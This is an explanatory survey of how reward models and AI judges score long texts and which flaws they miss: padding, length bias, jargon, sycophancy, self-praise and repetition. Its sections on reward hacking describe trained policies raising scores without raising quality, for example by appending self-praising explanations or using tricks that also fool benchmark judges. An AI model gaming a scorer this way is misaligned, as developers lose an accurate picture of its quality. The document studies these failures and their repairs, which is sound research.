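# Flaws in Long Outputs That Reward Models and AI Judges Fail to Detect

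## How a long text becomes a score

Reward models and AI judges are language models that score text written by other language models. Developers use the scores to train a model to write better and to pick the best of several answers. They automate the scoring because a single training run can require 100,000 scores, too many for a team of human readers.

Long texts are harder to score. A reward model may give a report the same score with or without a false date on its sixth page, or a higher score after someone pads it. A developer who relies on the score then misjudges the model that wrote the report. Worse, a model trained on such scores tends to produce more of whatever raises them, including padding. Here, "scorer" means either a reward model or a judge where the difference does not matter.

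### Tokens, rollouts and the two uses of a score

A language model handles text in tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough estimate of 75 English words per 100 tokens, though the ratio varies with the model and the language. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on training language models, describes writing as a loop in which the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, adds it to the text and repeats. The model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt yields a different text each time, and both uses of a score depend on that variety.

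Reinforcement learning uses it to change the model. Researchers call the model in training the policy, and each text that it writes during training a rollout. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method, the policy writes several rollouts for one prompt and a scorer gives each of them a number r. Each rollout's "advantage" A is its own score minus the average score of its group of G rollouts:

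A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

If four rollouts score 2, 3, 3 and 6, the average is 3.5, so the last has an advantage of +2.5 and the others have −1.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The training program then adjusts the policy to make the last text more likely and the other three less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used 16 rollouts for each of 32 prompts at every step for 200 steps, or just over 100,000 rollouts in total.

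Training assigns a single advantage to the whole text, so if the best rollout has a good opening and an invented statistic near the end, the update reinforces both. Because each rollout is compared only with others in its group, a fault that all of them share equally doesn't lower the advantage of any.

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens, or about 10,500 words. Three scorers rated each text, one for length, one for writing quality and one for format. The training program computed an advantage from each rating (dividing by the spread of the group's scores, as some versions of GRPO do) and averaged the three, so a single number guided the policy's training on some 10,000 words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their writing scorer is not meant to cover fine-grained factual accuracy, so a wrong date in the middle of such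 a text could easily leave the reward unchanged.

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to a prompt, the scorer rates them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 (a row of numbers from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), the user gets the first. This doesn't change the model. A related method, rejection sampling, trains the model on the highest-scoring answers, including any flaws the scorer missed.

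### Three kinds of scorer

Developers make a reward model from an ordinary language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number instead of the next token. The model processes the prompt and answer together and, at every token, computes a long list of numbers that represents the text up to that point. In the usual design, which Lambert sets out with code, only the last token's list goes to the extra layer, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get the score. An error on page two of a report can therefore affect the score only if it changes the list at the last token.

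The reward model learns from contrastive pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label that marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the strength is written as e to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

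P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the preferred one. A gap of 1 between the scores gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones until the predicted chances fit the labels as well as they can.

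The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give the same prediction as scores of 8 and 7, and the absolute value has no probabilistic meaning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also stresses. On its own, a score of 4.1 doesn't show whether a report is good. It also doesn't show whether the reward model registered a particular flaw, because checking that requires a second text to compare.

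A judge is a language model with written instructions to assess an answer. It needs no extra layer and often no special training. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. Under these instructions, the judge must compare two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and finish with a verdict for A, B or a tie. It must also not let length influence the result, which is hard to reconcile with judging level of detail, since more detail nearly always takes more words.

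A judge can also rate one text at a time, say from 1 to 10, or choose the best of a larger set. The format affects the judge's accuracy. For most prompts in *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), the scorer had to put one good answer ahead of three worse ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, succeeded in 73.6% of cases when it chose among the answers side by side, and in 40.8% when it scored each separately. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to ties, because judges often gave the same score to answers of similar quality and the benchmark counted a tie as a failure. Ties are a loss in training too, because two rollouts with the same score receive the same advantage and the policy learns nothing from the difference between them. Reward models rarely tie, because their scores can take any value. One with only 3 billion parameters did best on the benchmark,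 at 74.9%, slightly above the best judge.

The remaining kind of scorer is a judge with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it checks one by one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion had a label that set its weight: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for a "pitfall" that the answer should avoid. The judge decided yes or no on each criterion, and the score was the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

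Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has four weighted criteria: the answer should name the likely cause (1.0), explain when to call an ambulance (0.7), list the side effects of the usual drug (0.3) and avoid misinformation (0.9). An answer that does everything except list the side effects scores 2.6 / 2.9, or 0.90. Adding 600 words of accurate but pointless background would leave the score at 0.90, because no criterion covers padding and anything the rubric omits has no effect on the score.

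*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula that also allows negative weights, so that a criterion can name a fault and add to the score when the judge finds the fault absent. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked best in their experiments. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than models trained on a judge's scores without a rubric. A single score can in principle reflect faults outside the rubric, but it doesn't show how the judge weighed them.

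### Three senses of a missed flaw

A scorer can "miss" a flaw in the sense that the flaw does not change the score. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 matched pairs of short stories, which differed only in that one version contained an inconsistency such as the one in the title. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 out of 7 for coherence and the incoherent ones 6.61, which is practically no difference. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, separated them by more than a point and a half, so the result depends a good deal on which model is the judge.

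Length can raise a text's score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model ranked a long, step-by-step answer above a short one, even though the long answer was wrong and ignored the required format, while the short one was correct and followed it. The model's confusion of wordiness with quality grew worse as n increased in best-of-n selection, because a larger pool of answers contains more elaborate ones.

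The score may also fall because of a flaw, as it should, but other features of the text can outweigh the fall. If a false claim lowers an answer's score by 0.4 and extra detail raises it by 0.9, the answer scores 0.5 higher than a plainer one without the error, and Bradley–Terry gives it a 62% chance of being preferred. Testing the scorer on a matched pair that differs only in the false claim would not reveal this, because the scorer does mark the claim down. Yet best-of-n would still select the answer with the false claim, and reinforcement learning would still reinforce it.

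Mahmoud and colleagues found something of this sort in medicine and science. Strong judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without one preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. It is hard to say how much of this result comes from gains in completeness outweighing the other losses, because the rubrics left out some important failings altogether, and those would not have lowered the score at all.

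### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without raising quality, or while lowering it. A scorer's failure to detect a flaw can be harmless as long as few texts contain that flaw. Hacking begins when optimisation starts to reinforce the flaw, which requires no intention to cheat. Some rollouts happen to contain a flaw that the scorer rewards, they get positive advantages, and the flaw becomes more common in the next batch.

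In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use compression to explain why a scorer always has flaws to exploit. People want many things from a text, including truthfulness and the right tone, and the scorer reduces them all to one number. Very different texts, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, then get the same score, and training pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce.

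The usual sign of hacking is a training score that climbs while an independent measure of quality falls. Baldo and colleagues trained one policy to reply to counselling patients and another to write stories, each against a reward model. Both reward-model scores rose steadily, but the counselling policy peaked at 3.69 on an outside benchmark of mental-health conversations and finished at 3.37, and the story-writing policy fell from 58.9 to 54.8 on a creative-writing benchmark. Best-of-n can show the same pattern without training. As n grows, true quality may improve up to a threshold and then decline, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

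Mahmoud and colleagues checked the training scores against a panel of stronger judges that took no part in training. When a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training score, that score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench result peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a more accurate training judge, the HealthBench result kept improving until the end of training.

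This sign is only as reliable as the independent measure, and Mahmoud and colleagues call their own panel a stronger reference, not the truth. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. They planted a known bias by adding a bonus whenever an answer praised itself. The policy trained with this bonus scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, while a policy trained without it scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, with 10.5 against 8.5, so Arena-Hard alone would not have revealed the hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the tricks the policy had learned also worked on the Arena-Hard judge.

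### What counts as long

Huang and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks for reward models used answers of tens to hundreds of tokens. Answers in their own benchmark run from 200 to 36,545 tokens (about 150 to 27,000 words), and the chosen answers average 3,208 tokens. They also ran a planted-flaw test, which inserts a known error into a text and checks whether the score falls, on texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Stories like the one about Mary belong at the bottom of the range. A scorer that misses a contradiction in a short story is unlikely to catch it in a forty-page report. Success on the story is weaker evidence, because the scorer may still miss the contradiction in the longer text.

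Wu and colleagues name incoherence, internal contradiction, repetitive phrasing, drift from the topic and collapse of structure as the common failings of long machine-written texts. For the question of what scorers overlook, the kinds of flaw that matter most are these:

- padding and repetition within one text
- a single error deep in an otherwise sound text
- contradictions, and parts that do not fit together
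- claims that touch on a required point without making it
- habits that look harmless in one answer and show only across many

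## What training on chosen and rejected pairs leaves out

The label on a contrastive pair shows which answer was chosen, but not why. Suppose the chosen report has better sources and a clearer layout than the rejected one, and both contain the same false date. Training will teach the reward model to favor both better sources and clearer layouts, even if only one of them decided the choice, and will teach it nothing about the date. This accounts for many of the flaws that reward models ignore and some that they reward.

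### How one pair moves the weights

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features of the text, such as the number of sourced facts or the presence of a list:

r = w_1·f_1 + w_2·f_2 + … + w_k·f_k

Write Δr for the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the chosen answer a probability σ(Δr) of winning, and training minimises the pairwise loss, −log σ(Δr), which is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the label and large when it confidently predicts the opposite. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and Δr changes with each weight in proportion to the difference between the two answers on that feature. One training step with learning rate η therefore changes each weight by

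η × (1 − σ(Δr)) × (f_j of the chosen answer − f_j of the rejected answer)

Suppose the chosen answer has five sourced facts, a list and one false date, while the rejected answer has three sourced facts, no list and one false date. If all the weights start at zero, the scores are equal and 1 − σ(Δr) is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on sourced facts rises by 0.10 and the weight on lists by 0.05. The weight on false dates stays at zero because both answers have one, and it would also stay at zero if neither did. Only a pair in which one answer has the flaw and the other doesn't can change that weight.

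The reward model learns to favor the list here even if the person who labelled the pair cared only about the facts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this to the loss, which models the label but not which qualities decided it or how much each one counted.

The last layer of a real reward model computes a weighted sum of the numbers at the final token, rather than of a hand-made list of features. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) shows that the formula is exact for this layer. Training also changes how the earlier layers compute those numbers, so the effect of a false date on the score can drift as a by-product of learning something else, and no label controls where it ends up.

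### Flaws in both answers, or in neither

When the chosen and rejected answers come from the same model, they tend to share the same traits. For example, two long reports may both restate their main point at the end of every section. Because the reports don't differ in this respect, training on the pair leaves the reward model's initial bias for or against such repetition unchanged, however much readers dislike it.

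In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deleted every example that contained bold text or lists from a public collection of preference pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. They then tested it on 200 matched pairs for each format, so that an indifferent model would pick the formatted version half the time. It picked lists in 51% of cases but bold text in 57.5%, although its training pairs contained no bold text. With 200 pairs that is only a modest lean, but it is consistent with the fact that removing a feature from the training pairs doesn't set the model's weight on it to zero.

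A flaw that distinguishes the two answers may still have little effect on training. Xie and colleagues point out that the size of an update depends on the distance between the two answers' internal representations as well as on how wrong the prediction was. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, they found that updates still grew with distance. On RewardBench, a public benchmark of labelled pairs, the reasoning pairs had the closest representations and produced the weakest updates, even though a single logical error can determine which answer is better. Dividing each pair's loss by the distance between its representations improved accuracy in that category by more than 5% in some settings. A long report and a copy with one wrong figure probably also have very close representations, so a reward model would learn slowly from that pair under the ordinary loss.

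### Features that merely accompany the better answer

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train several leading open reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured like a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time.

Imagine a reward model whose only feature is structure, worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. Pairs in which both answers or neither have structure contribute nothing. In the mixed pairs, the structured answer's wins push the weight w up and its losses push it down, and the two balance when

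0.655 × (1 − σ(w)) = 0.345 × σ(w)

This gives σ(w) = 0.655, so w = ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64. The fitted model gives the structured answer a 65.5% chance of winning, which exactly matches how often people choose it.

When answers differ only in structure, best-of-n always picks a structured one, although people preferred the unstructured answer in more than a third of the pairs where only one answer was structured. In GRPO, if half of a group's rollouts are structured and they are otherwise equal, the structured ones get an advantage of +0.32 and the others −0.32. Versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores change these advantages to +1 and −1, and would do so even if the reward model's weight on structure were only 0.01. Optimisation can thus turn a slight majority preference in the data into a policy that consistently produces structured answers.

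When a reward model uses other features besides structure, structure gets only part of the weight, and its share depends on what else the model can measure. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that in mathematics, for example, reward models struggle to learn whether an answer is correct, which requires checking the steps, and instead rely on how detailed the solution is.

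In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse the problem for direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the pairwise loss directly to the policy, without a separate reward model. They distinguish two ways an irrelevant feature can gain weight. It may be more common in chosen answers, as structure is in the Skywork pairs. Or it may vary together with a feature that does matter and so pick up some of that feature's predictive power. For example, careful writers may both check their dates and add tables. Both depend only on the kind of pairs in the data, so ten times as many pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.64 more precise but not smaller.

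Very few pairs can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues took their filtered collection of 71,600 pairs and added matched pairs in which the formatted version was always the chosen one. Adding 0.7%, or about 500 pairs, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%, and in a separate run raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Adding only 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%. The filtering helps explain this, because no other pair in the collection contained a list, so no pair reduced the weight the model gave to lists. The two responses in each added pair were also nearly identical, and Xie and colleagues expect such pairs to produce weak updates. Perhaps weak updates suffice for formatting because a language model can represent it so easily, but we can't assume the same for a wrong date.

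The bias then passed into the policies that Zhang and colleagues trained with these reward models. The reward model trained only on the filtered pairs also made policies use more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger in methods that repeatedly sample new answers from the policy and score them, because they keep finding more of what the reward model scores highly.

### What "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog" measured

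Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models and judges overvalue five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. Natural answers differ in many ways at once, so they made their own pairs. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to amplify one feature, for example by adding technical terms, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Because rewriting itself changes a text, they compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original.

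Each feature had 100 questions. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from real users of a chatbot comparison site, the sycophancy questions contained an opinion, and the vagueness questions were about language-technology research. Four reward models trained on the Skywork pairs scored the answers, and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared them. Three people also compared each pair, and the majority decided. Judging vagueness required expertise, so the researchers compared those pairs themselves.

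The study reports "skew", the share of pairs in which a scorer prefers the version with the amplified feature, and "miscalibration", the share in which the scorer disagrees with the human majority. Choosing at random would give a miscalibration of about 50%. The average across the five features was 39.4%, but the reward models exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. The judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

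Structure was the mildest case. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. A strong preference therefore does not prove an error, since readers may want a list in answer to a short question.

Jargon is the clearest example of the accompanying-feature problem. In the Skywork pairs where only one answer had jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. When answers were rewritten to isolate the effect of jargon, people preferred the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time, while reward models preferred it 47.5% of the time. The jargon in the Skywork pairs may have appeared in answers that were better for other reasons, and the reward models may have learned to favor the jargon itself. But the two datasets involved different people and questions, so some of the gap may have other causes.

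Across all five features, a reward model tended to choose the response with more of the feature (correlation +0.36), while people leaned slightly against it (−0.12). The link to training data is fairly direct for the reward models, but it is a guess for the three commercial judges because their developers haven't published the training data.

The texts were mostly short. Many of the questions were single sentences, and in the repair experiments that followed, training cut off texts at 512 tokens, or about 380 words. Rewriting a short answer changes the feature throughout, but a 5,000-word report can be concrete in nine sections and vague in the tenth. The study doesn't show whether a reward model's score would respond to one vague section. It also doesn't test flaws that involve widely separated passages, such as a conclusion that contradicts the introduction.

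### Why accuracy on held-out pairs looks fine

Developers usually check a reward model on pairs they kept out of training. If these come from the same source as the training pairs, they contain the same coincidences. In the one-feature example, a positive weight on structure predicts 65.5% of the held-out mixed pairs correctly, whether the weight is 0.64 or 6.4. Setting it to zero would reduce accuracy on those pairs to 50%, so the shortcut improves the model's result on the check. If both answers in each held-out pair share a flaw, the check can't show whether the model detects it.

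Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model preferred bold text in 89% of matched pairs and lists in 92.5%. They trained a second model with two output layers and a penalty that pushed everything correlated with formatting into one of them, then used only the other layer's score. This model preferred bold text in 50.5% of pairs and lists in 53%. The researchers also compared the two models on RewardBench, after removing pairs that formatting could decide. Their scores differed by less than 1.5 points in three of the four categories, and the second model scored 4.6 points higher in reasoning. These scores would not have revealed the first model's strong preference for lists.

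In an earlier experiment, described in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each model size on the same data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. Held-out accuracy barely varied. On a summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 candidate answers, they gave their top scores to different answers more than half the time. The training pairs did not fully determine which answer a model would prefer, so the preference also depended on the random seed. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement because it moved the policy's outputs away from the kind of text on which the reward models had learned to agree.

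These models were small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compares two reward models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. They performed similarly on preference tests, but training with the larger one produced notably better policies. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much a reward model improved the policy. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training predicted this improvement substantially better, so part of the problem is that the benchmark uses different prompts.

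*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no set of scores can reproduce people's preferences exactly through the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting reward model depends on which answers were in the pairs. A policy's answers change during training, so even the reward model that best fits the original pairs can fit the later answers poorly.

### Rejected answers that are too easy

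An easy way to produce pairs is to have a strong model write the chosen answers and a weaker one the rejected answers. But once the reward model has learned to tell the two apart by fluency or layout, the gap between their scores, Δr, widens and the updates shrink, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* also notes. The updates scale with 1 − σ(Δr), which is 0.0067 at a gap of 5, about 75 times smaller than at a gap of zero. If the weaker model's answer also contains an invented statistic, the reward model will then learn almost nothing about it from that pair.

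*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the pairs may teach format preferences or coarse refusals but not subtle truthfulness. It adds that very similar answers are expensive to label and that people label them less reliably.

Using a single pair of models can also teach accidental differences between them. If one model writes all the chosen answers and always ends with a summary, while the other never does, the answer with a summary wins every pair. If the summary is the only feature in the fit, its weight has no finite optimum and keeps growing as long as training continues. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that such accidental signals are more likely with few generating models than with a large and varied pool. In its experiments, DPO on pairs from two fixed models performed poorly, and its training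 curves differed substantially from those for pairs from a pool of models with an outside judge. The curves should have looked similar if both datasets had taught the same preference.

Harder pairs, whose answers are closer in quality, do not always give better results. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports DPO runs on 5,000 pairs each in which pairs with large quality gaps worked better than pairs with small ones, perhaps because tiny differences between near-identical answers make the updates unstable. The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to mostly everyday requests. One of its two scores corrects for length, but neither corrects for lists or bold text, which Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 favours. The result is therefore good evidence that pairs with large gaps help a model win such comparisons, but much weaker evidence that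 they would help a reward model find a subtle error in a long report.

### Repairs

The most direct fix is to add training pairs that lower the unwanted weight. Bharadwaj and colleagues found training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The plain answer remained the chosen one, so the feature difference became negative and each pair lowered the weight. They fine-tuned the four reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these "counterfactual" pairs per feature, and for structure and jargon they also mixed in some ordinary examples. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and RewardBench scores hardly changed.

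The average hides large differences between the features, as the results from Bharadwaj and colleagues show:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
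| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the slight rises for sycophancy and structure to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. In the one-feature example, structure wins 65.5 of every 100 mixed pairs, so adding only 31 pairs in which it loses for every 100 brings its weight to zero, and adding more makes the weight negative. The reward model would then penalise structure even where readers want it.

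Ties avoid this. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the unwanted feature, with each labelled the winner half the time. If the weight on structure is 0.64, the two labels push it by an average of ½ × (0.345 − 0.655) = −0.155 before the learning rate is applied. This push disappears when the weight reaches zero, so ties can't drive it below zero. The original pairs still push the weight up, however, and adding as many ties as there are mixed pairs reduces it from 0.64 to 0.31.

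Some ties help more than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) ranks them by how strongly the trained model already prefers one of the two answers, since a tie to which the model is indifferent changes nothing. In one test, a small language model recommended hotels after training on data in which irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, happened to go with better hotels. When the researchers reversed that correlation, a model trained with 500 selected ties was right 92.1% of the time, against 74.6% with 500 random ones. The researchers controlled the irrelevant details in these tests, so they knew each tie was real, but someone has to judge whether two long reports are equally good. In a forum discussion of the method, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, one of its developers agrees that ties can't improve a model beyond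 the best measure of quality available for building them.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, leave the pairs alone and edit the finished reward model. Their method first trains a small auxiliary network to recognise seven attributes in the reward model's internal numbers: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each attribute it finds the direction C in which those numbers tend to move as the attribute increases. It then removes part of the last layer's weights w along that direction:

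w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

With λ = 1, the edit removes the entire component of w along C. The method chooses λ for each attribute so that accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs falls by no more than a set amount. For a new collection of answers, the method selects the attributes that most affect the scores, without needing to know which answers people prefer.

Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks of misleading style. The largest gain came on 1,000 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. The unedited models agreed with people on 32.8% of these pairs and the edited models on 50.8%, so the edits removed the bias but left the models no better than chance on these pairs. In a GRPO run with one of the edited models, a policy's answers averaged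 285 words instead of 331, and an outside judge rated them slightly better and less sycophantic. With a second policy, quality was unchanged.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and a newly discovered preference for the styles of particular models. They sort such failures by whether a linear edit can fix them.

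Fixing one bias can also worsen another. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers retrained it to remove several known biases other than formatting bias. Its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Someone also has to name the feature before these repairs can start. BiasReducer's seven attributes don't include false statements or contradictions, and adding them would not be enough, because the method works by removing weight. It can stop a reward model from favouring confident wording. But if the training pairs never taught the model to penalise false dates, removing weight cannot uncover a penalty, and the developer needs new pairs in which one answer has the false date and the other has the right one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds counterfactual examples to separate what makes an answer good from what merely tends to go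 with it.

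## Padding and repetition within one text

Padding is text that adds length but no information the reader needs. When a padded answer outscores a plain one, the scorer may be rewarding length as such. It may also just fail to notice that the added text is empty, so that padding costs nothing and some other difference decides. But longer answers often score higher because they contain more, and then they deserve it. A toy scorer keeps these cases apart:

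r = a × (useful facts) + b × (words) − c × (empty words)

Here a is the deserved credit for detail, b is positive if the judge favors length, and c is zero if it fails to detect padding. Most attempted repairs lower b, but they can also reduce a and usually leave c at zero.

### The taste for length since 2023

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and others, 2023) found that in three settings, most of the rise in reward during training came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from training with a real reward model. The paper traced the bias toward length mainly to the reward models, which had learned it from the preference data.

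Newer reward models also favor longer answers. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained two reward models in the standard way, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Gemma2-9B, and split the test pairs by which answer was longer. When people had chosen the longer answer, both models scored it higher about 81% of the time. When people had chosen the shorter one, the Qwen model scored it higher 57% of the time and the Gemma model 48%, slightly below chance. Pairs in which the shorter answer wins may also be harder to judge for other reasons, but difficulty alone is unlikely to push a model below chance.

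### Answers that praise themselves

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, looked at what the extra length consists of. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter model twice, mainly on Chinese writing tasks. With an ordinary reward model and GRPO, its answers had an average length of 1,872, and the explanations appended to them averaged 417. These explanations justified or praised the answer, often at length and sometimes when the answer had not done what the user asked. With a different scorer and training method, the averages were 1,292 and 58. (The paper gives no unit. For Chinese text it could be characters or tokens.)

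If the first figure in each pair includes the second, the explanations account for 62% of the difference in length. Without them, the answers from the first run would still be 18% longer, and the averages can't show whether that remainder was padding or detail. A model trained only on example answers averaged 1,251 and 125 on the same measures, so the habit existed before reinforcement learning, and the ordinary reward model made it much worse.

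The scorer in the second run was a judge that Jia and colleagues had trained to compare two answers. It writes criteria for the request, then a critique of both answers, and then a score from 0 to 10 for each. Its instructions are to lower the mark for relevance when an answer includes unnecessary information. If the judge follows them, c in the toy scorer should be positive. During training, the program picks one rollout at random as a reference. Every rollout that beats it gets an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1.

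The two runs differed in both the scorer and the training method, so the comparison doesn't show which of these cut the explanations, or that the explanations disappeared. Another pair of runs began from a model already trained to write. One test request was for the text of a farewell card to a cat after 15 years together. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model delivered four cards and notes on their design, while the other delivered one card, also with design notes. People compared the two policies on 166 requests and called 120 a tie. They preferred the second policy in 28 cases and the first in 18, a margin that chance could easily produce.

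The ordinary reward model was more accurate on held-out pairs of creative writing, agreeing with people 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the other model. Yet some answers from the policy trained with it turned into gibberish. That policy still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, while the policy with shorter answers scored 8.29. On an in-house test, the policy with shorter answers scored higher, 3.84 to 2.83. WritingBench uses a 7-billion-parameter judge, and Wu and colleagues independently suspected that particular words and sentences could inflate its scores.

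### A stronger judge also lengthens answers

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, programming, translation and chat. They compared several sources of reward, including GPT-5 as a judge and their own system, in which an AI agent picks a scoring tool for each prompt. The agent can fetch a reward model from a public repository or write a short program, such as one that checks the final number in a maths answer and gives no reward for extra words.

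Feng and colleagues report that training with the GPT-5 judge made outputs 30% longer than training with partly rule-based rewards. The gap is larger in their detailed results. The Llama model's average output length was 203 after training with the GPT-5 judge and 142 after training with the agent's tools, a 43% difference. For the Qwen model, the averages were 1,462 and 986, a 48% difference. Outputs after training with the GPT-5 judge were also 33% longer for Llama and 37% longer for Qwen than before training.

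Some of this extra text may have been useful. The Qwen model's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 32% to 92% under the GPT-5 judge, and longer working may have contributed. But the model reached 94% with the agent's tools, while writing less on average across all the tasks. The evidence is less favourable for translation, which leaves little room for useful additions. On one translation test, GPT-5's rating of the Qwen model rose from 84.0 to 89.8, while BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, stayed at about 28. BLEU can give a good translation a low score if it uses different words. But GPT-5's ratings are weak evidence that the longer outputs were better, because GPT-5 was also the training judge.

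### Repeated words

A text can also repeat itself without growing longer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories of at most 1,024 tokens and measured how often the stories reused the same n-grams, or runs of n words. The repetition score was 11.51 before training. It rose to 13.58 after training with plain rubric rewards, in which a judge scores each story against the whole rubric at once. When the model was trained with rubric curriculum RL instead, the score fell to 7.52.

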